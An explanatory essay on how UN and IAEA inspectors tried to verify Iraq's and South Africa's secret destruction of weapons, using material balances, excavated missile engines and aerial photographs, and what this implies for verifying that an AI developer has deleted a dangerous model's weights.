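# Secret weapons destruction in Iraq and South Africa, and what it teaches about deleting AI models

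## What it takes to show that a weapon no longer exists

Disarmament verification means checking whether a state that says it has given up a weapon has done so. Inspectors do much of this by counting. They compare what the state reports with what they can see, measure and read in its files, and they watch as its soldiers or engineers cut up, burn or crush the weapons. In the early 1990s, Iraq and South Africa destroyed weapons in secret, with no inspectors watching. Iraq destroyed much of its banned arsenal in 1991, after the United Nations Security Council had ordered it to surrender that arsenal to inspectors. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it had publicly admitted having any. Both then asked outsiders to accept that the weapons were gone. South Africa largely succeeded, while Iraq's account was still in dispute when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.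 A company that deletes an artificial intelligence (AI) model because it judges the model too dangerous would have to prove something similar with less evidence.

Destroying a weapon often destroys the evidence of its destruction too. A bomb in a depot has a location, a shape and usually a serial number. After its owner blows it up, there are only fragments, any records that were kept, and the memories of the people who did the work. The more thorough the destruction, the less there is to check. Inspectors call it unilateral destruction when an owner destroys its weapons with no outside inspector present. Iraq declared that it had unilaterally destroyed more than 1,000 of its R-400 aerial bombs, but so little remained that inspectors could not account for about 500 of them, as they reported in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*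 (1999). Liquids leave even less behind. In UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a later team of UN inspectors wrote that one of their predecessors' major problems had been quantifying the chemical and biological agents and the missile fuel that Iraq might have destroyed unilaterally. An owner that destroyed all its weapons may therefore be unable to prove it, and an owner that secretly kept a few can present the same remains as evidence.

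Four bodies carried out checks in Iraq and South Africa. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's missile, chemical and biological programmes from 1991 to 1998. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which the Security Council created in 1999 to replace UNSCOM, inspected Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which normally checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, inspected the nuclear programmes of both countries. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. UNSCOM had no established method to follow because, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), no international system of on-site inspection existed in 1991 for missiles, chemical weapons or biological weapons.

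### The account and its starting total

Verification begins with a declaration, the owner's formal statement of what it had, made, used and destroyed. Inspectors test the declaration by drawing up a material balance, an account in which everything the owner made or imported must equal everything it used, destroyed or still holds. UNSCOM called this approach the cornerstone of its work on Iraq's missiles.

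A small invented stock shows how the account works. Suppose that a state declares 100 artillery shells.

| Entry | Shells | What supports the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 100 | Factory records |
| Used | 60 | Firing logs |
| Destroyed before witnesses | 30 | The witnesses' own count |
| Destroyed in secret | 10 | The owner's word |
| Still held | 0 | Subtraction |

The figures add up, but that is little evidence that they are true, because the state only had to subtract 90 from 100 to fill in the fourth row. A state with ten shells hidden in a barn would file the same declaration. Until somebody finds wreckage or a trustworthy record, inspectors can conclude only that the state holds between zero and ten shells.

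Even that range depends on the 100. In symbols, if *M* is the number made, *U* the number used, *W* the number destroyed before witnesses, *S* the number destroyed in secret and *H* the number still held, then

*H = M − U − W − S*

and any error in *M* passes undiminished into *H*. Say the factory really made 120. The declaration still adds up. Inspectors could dig at the secret site, recover the wreckage of all ten shells, match every piece to a serial number, and close the file with twenty shells still in the barn. An inflated figure for use does the same damage, since an army that fired 50 shells and reported 60 has ten to spare. The large entries matter most here. A 10 per cent error in the production total is as big as the entire secret destruction over which everyone is arguing.

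In July 1998, UNSCOM inspectors found an Iraqi document on the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s. According to the document, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical aerial bombs than it had declared using. Iraqi officials took the document back from the chief inspector, and UNSCOM told the Security Council that the discrepancy "invalidates the starting point" of its account of the chemical weapons left in 1991. The discrepancy did not prove that Iraq was hiding 6,000 bombs, since the document or the declaration may have been wrong. But nobody could any longer say how many bombs Iraq would have had to destroy in secret to have none left.

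The best protection is a starting total that comes from someone other than the owner. UNSCOM had one for Iraq's imported missiles, because the foreign supplier gave it delivery data and engine serial numbers. Elsewhere it often had to take Iraq's totals as given, and it warned the Security Council that accounting for a declared total did not verify the total itself. It declined to draw up a balance for biological weapons because it saw no firm basis for either side of the balance.

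### Correctness and completeness

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration, and the shell declaration could fail on either. Former agency staff describe how they arrived at these terms in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Correctness meant that a state had what it declared. Completeness meant that it had not diverted any of what it declared and had no undeclared material or activities. The staff argued over whether correctness implied completeness. The shells show that it does not, because every entry about the 100 shells could be accurate while the other 20 were missing from the declaration.

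Completeness is much harder to check than correctness, because no inspector can look everywhere. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the agency checked both. Inspectors checked correctness by verifying the amounts of uranium that South Africa had declared. To check completeness, they tried to work out how much there should have been. They calculated balances of uranium-235 (the isotope that makes highly enriched uranium usable in a bomb) for the enrichment plants, audited operating records, some dating back to the mid-1970s, and visited places that South Africa had not listed. They found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. A completeness check can seldom show more than that, and its value as evidence depends on how hard the inspectors looked and how likely they were to notice a gap.

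Showing that a weapon no longer exists also depends on what the declaration had to cover, because a list of material can be complete and still leave out what the material was for. In March 1993, six months after the IAEA reported, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons, which the inventory had not listed. In September 1993, after further work, the agency still found the declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with what the plant could have produced, as Olli Heinonen recounts in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

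### Who had to prove what

UN Security Council *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the related factories and laboratories. The resolution made a parallel demand for nuclear-weapon-usable material and related equipment, which the IAEA would oversee. Iraq had to accept immediate inspection of the sites it declared and any others UNSCOM chose. It then had to hand over its chemical and biological weapons to UNSCOM and destroy its missiles under UNSCOM's supervision. UNSCOM later described this as a three-step system: full disclosure by Iraq, verification of the disclosures, and destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" under international supervision.

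Destruction comes last in that sequence so that inspectors can count the weapons while they still exist. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons before disclosing them, so inspectors had to verify a disclosure about objects that no longer existed. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) lists this as the first lesson from his work as an inspector in Iraq and South Africa: do not destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analysed.

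The Council also decided that Iraq would bear the consequences of any doubt about its disarmament. The ban on imports from Iraq, and the related financial restrictions, would end only once the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required under the resolution's weapons provisions. UNSCOM therefore treated supplying evidence for both sides of the missile balance as "Iraq's responsibility alone". In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse this. It argued that UNSCOM must declare Iraq disarmed unless the inspectors could show that it still held banned items. UNSCOM refused. It argued that Iraq controlled access to the most basic information, so the risk of serious error would be high if the inspectors had to make the case.

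That argument is hard to fault when the owner is withholding files, as Iraq did until 1995, but it is weaker when the files no longer exist. UNMOVIC required supporting evidence even for Iraq's declaration that it had done nothing forbidden since 1998, and it is not obvious what could serve as evidence of that. ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* reports that after eleven weeks and more than 400 inspections, UNMOVIC's teams had found a small number of empty chemical munitions and no weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq still had to show credibly that there were none. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in March 2003 that for anything unaccounted for he needed above all credible accounts, "or the proscribed items, if they exist". An owner who has neither the items nor the papers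 cannot meet that demand, except perhaps through witnesses, and Blix's staff were by then trying to interview people who had taken part in the destruction.

If the owner bears the burden of proof, there also has to be a point at which the burden is met. In 1999 the Security Council required that each remaining task for Iraq be "clearly defined and precise", which UNMOVIC understood as protecting Iraq from shifting requirements. UNMOVIC conceded that an open question was usually easy to describe, but that it was often hard to list every way to settle it. Kelley writes that as late as 2003 the United States pressed the IAEA's inspectors to state publicly that unsettled issues remained, though these were minor and unlikely ever to be resolved. He adds that the Iraq Survey Group later confirmed virtually all of the IAEA's findings that Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2002 and 2003. Kelley was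 a participant with a record to defend, but whatever anyone's motives, an inquiry has no natural end if every gap counts against the owner, because secret destruction always leaves gaps.

### A state under no such order

South Africa faced none of these demands when it took its bombs apart. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five member states undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons, so it broke no promise by building them. It joined on 10 July 1991 and signed an agreement for IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material on 16 September (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*). By then the dismantling was over. The agreement required South Africa to declare its nuclear material but, as Kelley points out, not where the material came from or what it was for. In 1993 de Klerk disclosed the weapons and his government invited the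 IAEA to examine the former programme, though it had no legal duty to give that access.

A large legal difference between the two cases affected how outsiders interpreted the secrecy. No one had told South Africa to keep what it destroyed, but Iraq's unilateral destruction was itself a violation, so each missing fragment led outsiders to ask why Iraq had done it that way.

The two cases were closer in terms of evidence. Kelley judges that checking South Africa's account of the weapons themselves was especially difficult, because the devices were already in pieces and the government had destroyed most of the records. It helped that the uranium survived. Demetrius Perricos, who headed an IAEA team there, recalls in the PNNL conversations that South Africa had melted the uranium from its bombs into ingots and put them in a vault. Inspectors can weigh a nuclear bomb's most important ingredient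 after the bomb is gone, if it has been kept, but they can't weigh nerve agent that someone has burned or fuel that someone has poured away.

### Why the question arises for AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called model weights. During training, a computer adjusts these weights, often many billions of them, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips without paying to train it again, and can copy it like any other file. Copying leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works exactly as well.

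A developer may find that a model it trained could help people break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and announce that it has deleted the model. Rivals, regulators and the public must then decide whether to believe the announcement. A rival that suspects a hidden copy has a reason to keep a dangerous model of its own. A regulator may need to know whether the model is gone or has only been moved elsewhere.

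Deletion resembles the fourth row of the shell account, but the problems start in the first row. A factory can make only as many shells as its steel and explosive allow, and an importer's purchases appear in the seller's books. Copies of a file have no comparable limit. Backups, test versions and copies on a cloud provider's machines may exist without any one employee knowing of them all, so even an honest developer could declare too low a total. When the developer erases a copy, there are no fragments to dig up and no ingot to weigh. The empty storage looks the same whether the deleted copy was the last one or one of several.

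## Iraq's missiles: destroyed in secret, then dug up and counted

Of the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret, inspectors came closest to fully counting its imported missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Soviet Scud ballistic missiles, and by November 1997 UNSCOM could account for all but two. Iraqi engineers had modified more than half of the 819 into the Al Hussein, a longer-range version that could fly about 650 kilometres.

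The count took more than five years. It worked because UNSCOM had a list of the missiles from a source other than Iraq, and because enough of each engine remained to check against that list. For warheads, fuel and spare parts, the inspectors usually lacked one or the other, and they made much less progress.

### What Iraq declared and what it hid

In April 1991 Iraq declared 48 operational missiles to UNSCOM and hid 85. It declared 30 special warheads, UNSCOM's term for missile warheads built to carry a chemical or biological agent, and hid 45. UNSCOM gave these figures in a June 1998 briefing to the Security Council, part of which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) has published. UNSCOM concluded that, as soon as the Council passed Resolution 687, Iraq had decided to keep two-thirds of its operational missiles. That finding is in the full missile account of January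 1999, which the ambassadors Türk and van Walsum (1999) circulated to the Council in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*.

UNSCOM's inspectors watched the destruction of the 48 declared missiles in early July 1991. Iraq later said that by then it had decided to secretly destroy hidden weapons. It blew up the 85 missiles in mid-July and October and buried the wreckage in the desert. It said it had also disposed of missile fuel in August and September, and had blown up missile parts or melted them in foundries between July and November.

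By the end of 1991 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq was holding something back, and in March 1992 Iraq admitted it. The British inquiry into the Iraq war quotes the admission in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. Iraq had concealed "the greater part of its operational missile force", including 85 missiles, 8 launchers and more than 130 warheads. It claimed to have destroyed all of these in late July 1991 and said that the destruction "had not been fully documented or recorded". Iraq later changed both the date and the number of warheads. By 1998 it was declaring that it had secretly destroyed 210 warheads, perhaps partly because the newer total included some that were unfinished when the Gulf War ended.

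Iraq also became more definite about the missing records. In a letter to the Security Council on 17 November 1997, which UNSCOM quoted in its briefing, Iraq said the destruction was "entirely unrecorded". It explained that it had kept no written or visual records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

That can't have been quite true. Two years earlier Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed. After the 2003 invasion the Iraq Survey Group collected an official Iraqi paper dated 12 December 1997, less than a month after the letter. In it, officials cited two documents, dated 21 July and 22 October 1991, for the secret destruction of 118 imported warheads. The dates on those two documents suggest that somebody was keeping count at the time, though officials could have written the inventory years afterwards.

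### Forty-eight missiles in view, eighty-five out of sight

UNSCOM's inspectors verified the destruction of the 48 missiles as it happened, so they didn't have to dig up fragments, send them to a laboratory or interview soldiers. Within weeks, Iraq began destroying the 85 missiles, which were of the same kind. To account for those, UNSCOM needed Iraq's admission in 1992, an inventory in 1995, two years of excavation and laboratory work abroad. It reached its conclusion more than six years after the event, and with less certainty than it had about the 48 missiles its inspectors watched being destroyed.

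Besides the 85 missiles, UNSCOM had to explain what had happened to every other missile Iraq had ever imported.

| What became of the missiles | Number | How UNSCOM checked |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; outside sources for some firings |
| Tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; outside sources for a number of tests |
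| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; outside sources for nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; excavated engine remains |
| Total imported | 819 | Supplier's data |

The entries add up, but the largest of them, the 516 missiles fired at Iran, left room for error. If Iraq had overstated that figure by only 2 per cent, it would have had ten undeclared missiles, and digging at the destruction sites would not have revealed them. UNSCOM's outside sources covered some of the firings, particularly those from February to April 1988, when Iraq was bombarding Iranian cities and many people would have seen the missiles land. For the rest of that war UNSCOM relied on Iraq's own records, so its finding on all 819 missiles depends on the accuracy of those records.

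Iraq had better records than the ones it handed over. The Iraq Survey Group recovered an internal Iraqi list of all 819 missiles by serial number, which showed how nearly every one had been used or destroyed: in training, in a test, in the war with Iran, in the Gulf War, under UNSCOM or in secret. Iraq had reportedly never shown the list to the UN. Its official declaration of the secret destruction seems to have been based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and others who saw, or claimed to have seen, the missiles destroyed. The Iraq Survey Group thought this method was prone to error and unfit for an official declaration. Iraqi officials had probably prepared the internal list for technical meetings with UNSCOM in early 1998, but by then the inspectors had already done most of the matching themselves.

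### Matching engines to the supplier's list

UNSCOM called the supplier's delivery data and serial numbers essential to its account. These records limited how many missiles Iraq could be hiding, provided that nobody else had sold it any. UNSCOM had no evidence to confirm reports of other sellers.

The serial numbers also let inspectors match an engine fragment to a single missile if its number was still legible, so Iraq couldn't pass off one wreck as two. Inspectors dug up remains of the secretly destroyed missiles in 1996 and 1997 and had laboratories analyse them. This allowed UNSCOM to identify engine remains from 83 of the 85 missiles.

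Laboratory tests on one engine helped reveal an apparent error in Iraq's records. According to an Iraqi diary, engine 878426 had flown in a test on 28 December 1990. But its remains were found among the missiles that Iraq had destroyed in secret, and the tests indicated that it had never fired. According to Iraqi papers recovered by the Iraq Survey Group, engine 853667 had flown in its place. Without the wreckage, anyone relying on the diary would have counted a destroyed missile as fired and had no record of what happened to the missile that Iraq had actually fired.

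According to Iraq, UNSCOM claimed to have evidence that technicians had removed vital parts from some missiles before blowing them up, and had used those parts in others. In its reply, published in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 24 novembre 1997* (1997), Iraq said that American, French and Russian laboratories had examined the engine fragments, confirmed its account and found no proof that parts had been removed. Inspectors could use an engine number to identify an engine found in the desert, but not to tell whether it still had parts such as its fuel pump when it was blown up.

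UNMOVIC later acknowledged that its predecessor, UNSCOM, had not shared samples with Iraq, had mostly kept none for reference, and had sometimes relied on a single national laboratory. Iraq disputed several of the results. The engine work was less open to these criticisms if Iraq was right that laboratories in three countries took part. Iraq also cited the engine findings in its own defence.

On 21 November 1997, four days after Iraq wrote that it had kept no records, UNSCOM's commissioners met in an emergency session. The Security Council had asked for the meeting to make UNSCOM's work more effective, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997). The commissioners said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 imported missiles had been "effectively accounted for".

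After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group judged the accounting still incomplete for two missiles, serial numbers 853648 and 866417, which may be the two that UNSCOM had been missing. According to Iraq, the first missile's warhead had appeared in the debris in 1992, but nobody could find it when the debris was checked again in 1996. The only possible trace of the second was a nozzle with a partly illegible number, which had also been seen in 1992 and was also missing by 1996. It seems more likely that the wreckage was lost than that two missiles were hidden, though this explanation comes from Iraq's own files. Because of the four-year delay, the inspectors may have lost the evidence that would have completed the count.

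### Where the method failed

Besides the 85 missiles, the inventory of late 1995 listed seven that Iraq had built itself. Iraq said these were training missiles, or only engines, that it had given to the army and had destroyed together with the imported missiles. Excavators recovered thousands of pieces of imported missiles but none from these seven. In June 1998, Richard Butler, UNSCOM's executive chairman, reported Iraq's next explanation, that it had secretly removed the seven from the debris (Butler, 1998, *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, unofficial excerpt). He could not test this explanation because Iraq was the manufacturer, so there was no supplier to ask for serial numbers. UNSCOM made the seven missiles a priority because they might have been working weapons.

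The effort to account for Iraq's warheads partly succeeded. According to a United Nations report, Butler and Iraqi officials agreed in July 1997 that teams would dig up the remains of warheads and launchers to find out whether Iraq had really destroyed them. Digging started in August, and by June 1998 the teams had excavated every place where Iraq said warhead remains might lie. They could account for nearly all of the 45 special warheads, although laboratories found traces on some that did not match what Iraq said they had contained. About 50 conventional warheads were missing, roughly half imported and half Iraqi-made.

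Iraq said that the explosions had scattered the pieces and that local people had collected the metal. Both are plausible, but the inspectors couldn't compensate for the loss as they had with the engines. They counted the Iraqi-made warheads by looking for an imported ring in their structure, but Iraq had supplied no production records to show how many there should be. The records of firings in the 1991 Gulf War did not give the warheads' serial numbers, so nobody could say which of the fired warheads had been imported and which Iraq had made.

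Because fifty spare warheads would have been of little use without missiles to carry them, UNSCOM treated the missing warheads as a possible sign that Iraq still had missiles. It applied the same logic to the propellant, because it believed Iraq could use this fuel and oxidiser (the liquid that lets the fuel burn) only in the banned missiles. Iraq said it had secretly disposed of 137 tonnes of fuel and 407 tonnes of oxidiser, but it produced no inventory of that destruction and no documents for the amounts it had imported.

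UNSCOM used the technical requirements of the missiles and engine tests to estimate how much propellant Iraq had used. Its estimate for the oxidiser was 2,436 tonnes. A 10 per cent error in that figure would be about 244 tonnes, more than half the amount Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. Iraq would therefore have struggled to make this account balance even if its officials had been honest and remembered 1991 perfectly.

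Iraq also changed its account of the propellant. It first said that the tanks at the destruction site had been empty, and later, according to Butler, that nearly half had been full. In its United Nations letter of 24 November 1997, Iraq blamed the inspectors. It said they had seen the tanks in August and September 1991 and asked for them to be destroyed with flamethrowers and water, but had counted only the tanks because they were afraid to go near the contents. By 1997 the liquid had soaked into the ground. UNSCOM still listed the propellant as secretly destroyed and undocumented.

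The longest dispute concerned components for the missile engines that Iraq was trying to build. Iraq declared that it had blown up nine truckloads of them at Al Alam, near Tikrit. UNSCOM estimated that they weighed about 100 tonnes, but its 1997 excavation accounted for only 12. Iraq then said that it had returned in April or May 1992, dug up most of the missing parts and melted them down. Inspectors again found too little when they looked for the resulting blocks of metal, and Iraq said that it had thrown the rest into rivers. Inspectors searched the rivers in 1998 and recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of a declared two tonnes.

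The figures changed along with the explanations. In the January 1999 account that Türk and van Walsum circulated, the declared amount at Al Alam is 35 tonnes, not 100. UNSCOM had drawn on new information from Iraq in July 1998. Inspectors had supervised the recovery of 11 tonnes, and Iraq had collected another 2.2 on its own. Iraq attributed 15 more to the melting and 6 to local residents. These amounts add up to 34.2 of the 35 tonnes, but the gap had closed mainly because the declared total was now much lower. Beyond the 11 tonnes recovered under supervision, Iraq's word was the only support for most of the amount.

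Even a good match in weight proved little. Iraq said it had melted 77 tonnes of engine components and tools, and it showed the inspectors 91 metal blocks weighing 89 tonnes. But the foundries had been melting other material at the same time, and only 24 of the blocks contained any sign of missile engine parts.

UNSCOM did have an outside source for the turbopumps, which force propellant into the engine. The foreign supplier told it how many Iraq had ordered and received, and documents showed that 35 had arrived. Iraq declared that it had melted down practically all of them, but the metal blocks contained evidence of only three. An independent starting total was therefore not enough by itself. It had helped with the engines because explosives left pieces that inspectors could identify, but melting the turbopumps left almost nothing to count.

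UNSCOM could not balance the account by number or by weight, so it asked outside experts what Iraq had been able to make. In July 1998 the experts judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines, though it still had production problems, but could not make or assemble the gyroscopes needed to guide a missile. This made a large hidden force of Iraqi-built missiles unlikely, but it did not show what had happened to seven particular missiles on an army list. When inspections resumed in November 2002, UNMOVIC used UNSCOM's January 1999 balances as one of its two starting points.

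### Photographs and planted debris

Inspectors could sometimes check when Iraq had destroyed something, as well as how much. Governments flew surveillance aircraft for UNSCOM, and two of them shared satellite and aerial pictures case by case. UNMOVIC wrote that such pictures had helped identify missile-related destruction that Iraq had not declared.

Iraq declared, with a supporting document, that 15 special warheads had reached a site at Nibai at ten in the evening on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them there the next day. UNSCOM checked an aerial photograph of Nibai from 9 July and saw no warheads or signs of destruction. A photograph captures only a moment, but the physical evidence also counted against Iraq's account. For 15 biological warheads, apparently the same ones, UNSCOM's experts concluded from the remains that Iraq had not destroyed them all at once, as it had declared,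 and had kept some beyond the declared date in early July.

At Bismayah, Iraq showed inspectors where it said it had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991. The inspectors marked the spots with crosses large enough to see from the air, which let them find the same spots in older photographs. The photographs showed that nothing had happened there in July. UNSCOM raised this with Iraq in July 1997, and in August Iraq changed the date to October 1991. This was its third account of what had happened to several of the launchers. Before March 1992 Iraq had said that it lost them in the war with Iran, and after that it had said that it destroyed them in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM accused Iraq of coaching witnesses for six years to support the false July date.

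The launchers were indeed gone. The supplier confirmed that Iraq had imported ten for combat use. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of five, and in August 1997 inspectors identified remains of all ten. A count alone would have settled the matter, but the photographs showed that Iraq had kept working launchers about three months longer than it claimed, which raised the question of what else it had kept. When UNSCOM asked what those launchers had been for, Iraq's deputy prime minister ordered his experts not to discuss it.

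Butler gave a similar example from Taji, where Iraq said it had hidden 30 conventional warheads in five pits and destroyed them all by 17 July 1991. Photographs taken after 12 August showed people still digging there and removing things. UNSCOM also told the Council that some of Iraq's accounts had proved correct, so the photographs did not always contradict Iraq's claims.

The debris was less reliable than the photographs because Iraq had tampered with it. In the briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM reported that Iraq had planted, moved and removed pieces of weapons at some of the sites, even after Iraq's admission in March 1992. According to Butler, Iraq had scattered parts of conventional warheads where it claimed to have destroyed the 45 special warheads, and it used this false evidence to support its figures until February 1998. A scrap of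 one warhead can pass for a scrap of another, but the same trick would have been much harder with the imported engines, because each number on the supplier's list could account for only one missile.

In August 1997 inspectors found pieces of special warheads at a spot in Nibai where Iraq had not declared destroying any. Iraq said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. In February 1998 it admitted the spot was a separate destruction site. The next month it declared it had destroyed ten special warheads there, but UNSCOM had found the remains of fifteen.

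## Why Iraq was not believed, and what that cost

In 1998, while Iraqi officials were still revising their account of the warheads at Nibai, Iraq probably had no hidden missiles left. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles beyond 1991. In the key findings accompanying *Regime Strategic Intent*, it also judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's central claim was therefore largely true. But its officials had lied about so much that UNSCOM could not rely on their word, and the way they had destroyed the weapons left little other evidence.

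### Why Iraq hid its weapons and then destroyed them

According to the British Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM traced the deception to the spring of 1991, when it reported that a high-level committee had decided to hand over only part of Iraq's banned weapons and production capacity. The committee included Tariq Aziz, who later led Iraq's talks with the inspectors as deputy prime minister. UNSCOM deduced that Iraq planned to give up mostly its least modern weapons and keep the equipment and technical documents it would need to start again.

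Aziz gave Butler an explanation in Baghdad on 3 August 1998, and Iraqi television broadcast it. According to the transcript, *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks* (1998), he said the ceasefire had been unstable and President George H. W. Bush was threatening daily to resume the war, so Iraq held some missiles back. By July 1991, he said, the ceasefire had stabilised, and Iraq then destroyed the missiles but put off declaring them until tensions eased. This may explain why Iraq hid the missiles. It explains less convincingly why Iraq did not hand them over in July, when inspectors were in the country watching it destroy the declared ones, and it does not fit with Iraq keeping some missiles and launchers until October.

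Handing over the undeclared weapons would have meant admitting that the April declaration was false. Years later, the CIA concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in reaction to "unexpectedly thorough inspections", according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*. The Iraq Survey Group thought that Iraq had hidden missiles to help it rebuild its force, and gave them up when it realised that sanctions would not end quickly. On either account, keeping the hidden weapons had become risky, because if inspectors found them, it would prove that Iraq had lied and prolong the sanctions. By destroying the weapons in secret, Iraq could remove that risk without confessing.

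The Iraq Survey Group found that after the Security Council passed Resolution 687, Iraq's leaders decided not to declare their biological weapons programme and ordered their staff to erase all evidence of it. Keeping records of the destruction would have defeated the purpose, because a signed list of destroyed biological bombs would have been evidence that Iraq had made them. Hiding the programme also protected work that Iraq meant to continue. Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, its biological weapons factory, between 1992 and 1994, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that it abandoned the programme only in late 1995.

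### The cheater's dilemma

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that from 1991 to 2003 Iraq's leaders could not decide how much to reveal, because sanctions would stay if they kept denying and the Security Council was unlikely to lift them even if they revealed more.

Suppose an Iraqi official found a box of genuine weapons records in 1996. If he gave it to the inspectors, they would learn more about the weapons, but they would also learn that Iraq had lied when it said no such records existed, and they would ask what else it had kept. If he burned the box, the gap in Iraq's account of its weapons would remain. A state that had never lied could hand over the box and raise little suspicion.

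*The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, by the historian Helfont (2023), describes how American officials took Iraq's admissions about parts of its old programmes as proof of its dishonesty. They and UN officials increased the pressure, hoping to extract more admissions. Saddam Hussein eventually stopped cooperating. He told his advisers, "We can have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors; which do you want?"

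In August 1995 Saddam Hussein ordered his officials to cooperate fully, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer. She attributes part of Iraq's trouble to leaders who could not get subordinates to carry out their policy. An inspector who met an evasive official could not tell whether the official was following orders or ignoring them.

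Saddam also had a reason for secrecy in his fear of being overthrown. Helfont summarises Gregory Koblentz's research on the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam against coups and which he had also put in charge of hiding weapons in 1991. To explain that deception fully, Iraq would have had to open the agency to inspectors, and American intelligence had penetrated the inspection programme while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Analysts in Washington took his refusal to open the agency as a sign that he still had weapons.

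Helfont rejects the simpler, widely believed story that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. That story rests partly on an FBI interrogation in which Saddam said he feared an Iranian invasion, and partly on an Iraqi general who spoke of "deterrence by doubt". But the general later withdrew the claim, and scholars have found no such strategy in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records. In the late 1990s Saddam told a closed meeting of his leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He may well have wanted new weapons against Iran once sanctions ended, as the Iraq Survey Group concluded, but he could want that without pretending to have any in the meantime.

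### August 1995

UNSCOM divided its work in Iraq into the years before and after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, fled the country. The head of the biological weapons programme had reported to him, so he knew a great deal. After he left, Iraq gave UNSCOM many documents about its banned programmes. From these and Iraq's later disclosures, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years and had continued prohibited work even while UNSCOM was monitoring it.

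UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions that it had already reported to the Security Council. It had generally based them on "accepting Iraq's declarations at face value", as it admitted in the United Nations report of January 1999. After revising them, it demanded documents or physical evidence, investigated how Iraq had hidden things, and examined the secret destruction much more closely, which led to the excavations of 1996 and 1997.

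UNSCOM told the Council in April 1995, before Kamel fled, that Iraq had an offensive biological weapons programme. Its inspectors had worked this out from Iraq's purchases of equipment and of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had denied since August 1991 that Al Hakam made biological weapons. It admitted the programme partly in July 1995 and more fully in August. In 1998 Butler reminded Aziz that Iraqi officials had called the inspectors incompetent and their questions trivial throughout those years, and were doing so again.

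The new documents did not restore trust, because UNSCOM judged that Iraq had handed over only selected categories and kept the rest. Iraq answered many requests by saying that the papers no longer existed or that it could not find them. This was often untrue, because inspectors found some of the papers and Iraq later produced others.

The CIA took a more favourable view of Iraq's conduct only long after the war had begun. It finished an internal review, *Misreading Intentions*, in January 2006, and the National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation, obtained a heavily censored copy after almost six years. In a passage that the conservative website PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) reproduces, the reviewers wrote that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995. Outsiders acquired their best evidence of Iraq's lying at about the same time. Analysts had not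 spent enough time considering that Iraq might have changed, because Iraq had deceived them so often and its outward behaviour had changed so little.

"Mostly" is an important qualification, because Iraq was still using planted debris to support its warhead figures in 1998. The Iraq Survey Group found that, until the invasion, Iraq kept giving the UN false information about how it had moved and destroyed its biological agents.

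### "Do you have an evidence contrary to this truth?"

Butler went into the talks of 3 August 1998 with a plan for four to five more weeks of work. He told Aziz that the missile and chemical accounts were close to completion. The biological account was not, because outside experts had just concluded that they could not verify any part of its material balance. They advised against further reviews until Iraq offered new information.

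Aziz rejected the plan. He said only two questions mattered, whether Iraq still had banned weapons and whether it could still make them, and the answer to both was no. He told Butler to report this to the Security Council at once unless he had evidence to the contrary. Butler replied that he could not "make disarmament by declaration", as he reported in the United Nations' *Letter Dated 5 August 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). Council members would ask for his evidence, and only Iraq could supply it.

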